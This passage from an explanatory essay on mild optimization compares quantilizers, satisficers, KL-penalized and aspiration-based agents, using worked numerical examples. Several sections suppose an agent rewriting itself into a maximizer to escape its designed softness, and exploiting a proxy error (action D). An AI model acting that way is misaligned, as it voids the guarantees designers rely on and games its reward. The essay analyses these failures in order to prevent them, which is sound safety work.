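Quantilizers need that commitment. Suppose a 0.2-quantilizer makes a single choice over pairs of actions and draws a pair that begins with C. Under this plan, its second action has an average score of about 1.3. If it instead reapplied its rule at the second step, the average would be 2.2, so by its own rule it should abandon the plan. But the ratios to b would then multiply across the two steps, and the guarantee that the designers relied on would no longer hold. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to remember how much of its allowance it has already used and let that limit its current choice.

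### Would a soft agent stay soft?

An agent that can rewrite itself might abandon softness. Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this is a danger for satisficers, which he defines as agents that are content once their expected utility reaches a threshold. A maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same goal, since the satisficer sometimes passes up the better action. A satisficer still below its threshold may therefore find that the simplest plan is to turn itself into a maximizer, and nothing in its standard counts against doing so.

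A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. A contestant wants an expected 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximizer she would refuse them and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as one. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance would refuse the 9 without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in many situations.

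Other commenters blamed the definition. If utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, the agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but then it is a maximizer with a bounded utility, like the one that keeps checking its 1,000 paperclips. If the threshold instead applies to the expected number of paperclips, the agent would be satisfied by a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ of them. And an agent that had to stay above its threshold forever might blind itself once it got there, so that no new information could lower its expectations.

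The other soft rules differ in how well they prevent an agent from rewriting itself as a maximizer. Suppose that this rewrite is an action with a base probability of one in a million, that the rewritten agent would take D on each of the next 100 steps for a total reward of 600, and that the agent is subject to a KL penalty with τ = 2. Staying soft has a penalized score of about 108 over those steps. The penalty for the rewrite itself is 2·log(1,000,000), or about 28. If the penalty covers only the rewrite, rewriting scores about 572, and the agent should do it. If the penalty also covers what the rewritten agent does, the 100 choices of D subtract another 921, and the agent should stay as it is. Designers therefore have to define the penalty over everything that follows from an action, including the behaviour of successors.

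A 0.2-quantilizer would choose the rewriting action at most five times in a million decisions, or about once in 2,000 runs of 100 steps. Its decision rule doesn't discourage becoming a maximizer, but the cap applies to that action as to any other. Taylor et al. hope to go further and remove the incentive to self-modify or to hand computation over to the outside world. Designers might then be able to tune a system until its results were just good enough, without worrying that it would acquire more resources.

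### Hitting a target exactly

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have tried to design agents that do not maximize reward. Their aspiration-based agents try to match a target for expected total reward. At each step, the agent calculates the lowest and highest totals it can still reach, chooses an action or a mix of actions whose expected total equals the target, and adjusts the target for the next step.

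In the game show, the possible expected totals run from 8.5 to 9. An agent with a target of 8.75 would aim for 9.5 after winning the toss, by choosing 9 or 10 with equal probability. If it became a maximizer, its expected total would be 9 and it would miss the target, so it has a reason not to become one. For the same reason, it can turn down a better result that it could get without giving anything up.

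Many plans can meet the same target. In the four-action example, an agent can reach an expected score of 1.5 by choosing evenly between B and C, or by taking D a quarter of the time and A otherwise. If D is a worthless exploit, the first plan still yields a true reward of 1.5, while the second yields nothing. The agent therefore needs another criterion for choosing among these plans. Minimizing KL divergence from b gives a Gibbs rule with τ of about 2.1, which takes D 10% of the time. Dropping maximization removes the pressure to push U as high as possible, but the designers still have to specify which behaviour they trust.

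### Does mildness only slow the damage?

Critics of mild optimization object that it reduces the selection of errors without eliminating it. This description is accurate, since every soft rule in the four-action example takes D more often than people do.

The important question is whether the harm is bounded. A quantilizer's expected loss from overestimation is at most k/q per decision. If the designers hold that limit at 0.5, improving the proxy from k = 0.1 to k = 0.01 lets them reduce q from 0.2 to 0.02, which raises the expected score from 2.2 to 4.

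The objection is stronger when the harm can't be undone. At the earlier rate of one disaster per 100,000 base actions, people making 100,000 decisions would have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster, and a 0.2-quantilizer's chance could be as high as 99%. Some proponents accept this and want soft optimization only for early advanced systems that would help researchers find a more permanent solution.

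### The designer's decision and the agent's

Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish the designers' rationality from the agent's. Suppose the designers think there is a 10% chance that D is a disaster worth −94, and otherwise trust the scores. To them, an agent that takes U at face value and maximizes it has an expected value of −4, while the 0.2-quantilizer has an expected value of 1.70. If they had to choose between these two agents, they would maximize their own expected utility, in the ordinary sense, by building the quantilizer.

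The agent has no such reason. By its own estimates D is worth 6, so it loses value every time it holds back. This mismatch between its beliefs and its designers' beliefs makes self-modification attractive. If the designers could give the agent their 10% doubt about D, it would value D at −4 and take C every time, for a value of 2, and it would have no reason to modify itself. So the stopgap view is right when designers can express a doubt as a belief. But if they have only a number like k and a trusted b, the rule may be their only way to pass on the doubt.

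The designers' calculation also shows that the maximizer does better than the quantilizer when the chance of disaster is below 4%. At 1%, the maximizer is worth 5.0 and the quantilizer about 2.1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejected a uniform limit in 2025 because of such losses.

Randomizing is harder to defend, even for designers. The deterministic rule that penalizes rare actions chooses C, which is worth 2 to designers, more than they get from the quantilizer. McAlinn and Takanashi's 2026 result on spread-out decision rules applies to designers as much as to agents.

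The one exception resembles Manski's splitting of a population between treatments. Suppose designers deploy many copies of an agent with the same proxy errors, and think it 43% likely that the error is on D. The three rules in the table then have the same expected value, but copies that all take C or all take D succeed or fail together, while a large number of quantilizers average about 1.70 whether or not the error is on D. Risk-averse designers would therefore prefer the quantilizers, although randomizing has no benefit for a single copy considered alone.
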